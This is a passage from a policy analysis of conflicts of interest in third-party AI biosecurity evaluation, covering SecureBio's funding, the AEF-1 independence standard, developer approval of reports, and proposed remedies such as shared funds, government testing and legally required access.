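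Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a possible source of bias, because its employees donate to SecureBio, which also assesses Anthropic. The head of Detection has asked readers to point out anything unfairly positive about either company, or anything unfairly negative written to compensate. The head has also promised to object publicly, and resign if necessary, should anyone use Detection's funding to pressure the evaluators. That promise would help against an explicit threat, but it can't do much about a change in tone that nobody notices.

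### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's rules

Evaluators have tried to address these problems with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes SecureBio, publishes it. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. METR staff and SecureBio helped develop it, so evaluators wrote the rules for their own profession. They know where the pressure comes from, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet.

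Under AEF-1, a developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. SecureBio has turned the standard into more specific promises:

- On fees, it never accepts money that depends on the results.
- On methods, it decides how to run the assessment and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
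- On redaction, a developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information to remove. It can't remove a result because the result looks bad. SecureBio tells readers whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions.
- On publication, it releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it corrects its mistakes publicly.

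SecureBio also withholds hazardous information, guided by advice from academics, civil society and governments, and by the prompts that BioTIER marks for refusal. Other rules are meant to stop companies from training models to pass the tests. Companies don't receive the answers to SecureBio's private tests and get only summary scores, so they can't tell which questions a model failed. SecureBio also adds distinctive strings of text to its test files and can search for those strings to find leaks.

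On a plain reading, the rule on conflicts covers the $17.2 million grant. AEF-1 probably does not forbid the grant, because restricted funding for another division does not give the funder control, but a SecureBio report on an OpenAI model should mention the grant.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the standard. One checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out someone who recently resigned or finished a consulting contract, or who is waiting for a job offer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the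 job discussions from disclosures that METR published with its report, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them.

A second gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling the assessor but doesn't bar a rival, which might benefit from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public document shows Anthropic controlling Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write clinical guidelines. Someone with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

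The standard also can't remove the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access, and it doesn't require their donors to disclose stakes in AI companies. The lack of donor disclosure is important because the field is small. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how the Forum's members share staff, board members and charitable funders with one another and with the AI industry. Shared backgrounds are partly unavoidable, since the people who can test these models often learned how at the companies that build them. A few more questions about past jobs, job offers and donors would easily close most of the gaps in the checklist.

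### When a developer must approve the report

SecureBio's rules suit a normal pre-release assessment, in which it publishes its own account and the developer can only ask it to remove confidential details. The rules are a poor fit for its current work for Anthropic, because SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish in the first of Anthropic's three tiers.

SecureBio's promises may be technically compatible with the terms of its current review. The promises cover model assessments, and it is now reviewing a risk report. It promised to publish only where disclosure is "appropriate", without stating who decides. Its rule on redaction covers cuts to a report, not a refusal to allow the report at all. But blocking a whole report is a greater power than cutting a paragraph, so an evaluator that forbids cuts but lets the company block the report has given up most of the protection.

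The practical difference is in what readers learn when material is withheld. In its report on risks inside four AI companies, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. That helps readers judge how much the redactions matter. If Anthropic never approves SecureBio's review, there may be no published report to include such a statement, and outsiders won't know whether the review was critical, contained hazardous information or was just late.

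The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed, would allow companies only a time-limited process for redacting specific kinds of information. An arrangement that requires approval would not meet this condition. The letter covers only embedded evaluators, and SecureBio isn't one, but Samira Nedungadi, who leads engineering on SecureBio's AI team, signed it in a personal capacity.

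The letter would also make it harder for SecureBio to become an embedded evaluator. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and SecureBio licenses its tests to developers. SecureBio could stop licensing them, but it would lose income and developers would have worse tests. It could instead argue that the licenses are too small to count as significant business.

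SecureBio could still accept some work on these terms, since a private review can improve a company's decisions. It could ask for a deadline by which Anthropic must approve the report or explain its refusal. It could also ask for the right to announce that it finished the review and whether it agreed with the company's conclusion. Stating only whether it agreed would reveal no trade secrets or hazardous biology. Without a right like this, "confidential advice" would describe the work more accurately than "independent evaluation".

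### Do outside defenses let developers relax?

The grant raises another worry, which would remain even if every evaluator were independent. If OpenAI's leaders believe that someone else will catch an outbreak early, they might release more capable models or weaken their safeguards, and early detection would then replace some of OpenAI's own precautions instead of adding to them.

The main reply is that faster detection probably has little effect on developers' safeguards. Developers keep safeguards because they fear lawsuits, regulation and public anger, and because many of their employees care about the danger. Faster detection changes those motives very little. It also covers only some routes to large-scale harm, and it limits an attack without preventing it, so no sensible company would treat it as a full substitute for safeguards.

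If better detection cut the expected harm from each attack by 20%, attacks would have to become 25% more frequent for total harm to stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). One grant seems unlikely to make OpenAI careless enough to cause that increase. Detection also helps against natural outbreaks and against attackers who use another company's model or one they downloaded, and OpenAI's safeguards affect none of those.

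Critics answer that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity has not made OpenAI careful, so it is a poor reason for confidence. The head of Detection largely agrees that commercial pressure is outweighing caution, but draws the opposite conclusion about the grant, reasoning that a company that will push ahead regardless isn't waiting for better detection. That seems right as far as the company's own decisions go.

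The reply is weaker against the complaint that the grant gives OpenAI political cover. A lawmaker who hears that OpenAI's foundation spends millions on stopping pandemics may feel less urgency about regulating OpenAI, even if nothing inside the company has changed. The head of Detection calls this the largest concern about the grant, but notes that a foundation looking for good publicity could find much easier causes than engineered pathogens. The best defense is to judge the company by what it does itself, so the Foundation's grant should not count when someone asks whether OpenAI tested a model properly before release.

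Detection expects that refusing all funding linked to OpenAI would have delayed its work by about six months. If it had also turned down donations from Anthropic employees and from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, it might have had to shrink drastically.

### What laws and agreements require

Much of the influence described above exists because outside evaluation is mostly optional. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring it. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from their most powerful models, and must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluators only if the model is no riskier than one that has already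 gone through the process, or if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

The second exception could matter a lot in biology, where few organizations have both the virologists and the security to do the work. How often companies can use it will depend on how "qualified" and "independent" are defined. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on those two words.

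American states have mostly created institutions and disclosure rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outsiders were involved. The law doesn't require them to use third parties. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on the bills, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess.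 Virginia has only ordered a study of a similar system, which SecureBio describes as voluntary, with a seal of approval for companies that pass.

Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is not legally binding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an evaluator with no expertise in biology.

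Developers separately give the federal government access to models for up to 30 days before release, under an executive order from June 2026. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticizes the White House for keeping the framework secret and sees little legal basis for it beyond pressure on the companies. A bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add independent audits. Until it or a similar law passes, none of these American measures guarantees that an outside biologist will test a new model and report the results publicly.

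### Comparing the remedies

The proposed remedies deal with different kinds of influence, so the table sets each one against the ways a developer can exert it.

| Remedy | Payment | Choice of evaluator | Scope | Future access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators refuse fees | Solved for fees, not for donations | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Companies pay into a shared fund | Much weaker | Solved if the fund assigns evaluators | Better if the fund sets it | Unchanged |
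| Governments pay for testing | Solved | Solved for government tests | Better, if the developer cooperates | Unchanged without a law |
| The law requires access | Unchanged | Solved only if someone else chooses | Solved if the law sets a minimum | Mostly solved |

Refusing fees is the only remedy an evaluator can adopt alone. It sends a clear signal, but the evaluator still needs funding, and much of the philanthropic money in this field comes from people who made their money in AI or invested it there. Evaluators that charge nothing may also accept other kinds of help. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it free access to their models, including tokens, for evaluations, research and engineering.

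With a shared fund, an evaluator's fee would not come from a particular client. Tech Policy Press proposes that the big developers pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. The Forum is the companies' own body and already runs the AI Safety Fund, so it would be convenient at first but unsuitable in the long term. If it picked the evaluators, the companies would jointly influence who evaluates them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly treats collecting the money, distributing it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate problems. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists wants would both accredit and fund evaluators, which is efficient but would give one body a great deal of power over a small profession.

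Government testers don't have to please a paying client. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that outside testers gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. But governments may want to help their own AI industry or keep results secret, and they can cut the testers' budgets. The institute also thinks the science of testing isn't yet developed enough for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

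A legal right of access would do the most to protect evaluators' independence, because a company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by excluding it from testing of the next release. SecureBio proposes a milder version for the United States, in which the government would buy or use only models that had undergone an independent biological evaluation, and developers that submitted to testing and fixed the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. The purchasing rule would give companies a strong commercial reason to cooperate, but the legal protection is riskier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. That could happen if a company chose a lenient evaluator and then cited the result in court. SecureBio would also gain business from mandatory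 testing, although that doesn't make the idea wrong. Any protection from lawsuits should apply only if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator and the evaluator was free to publish.
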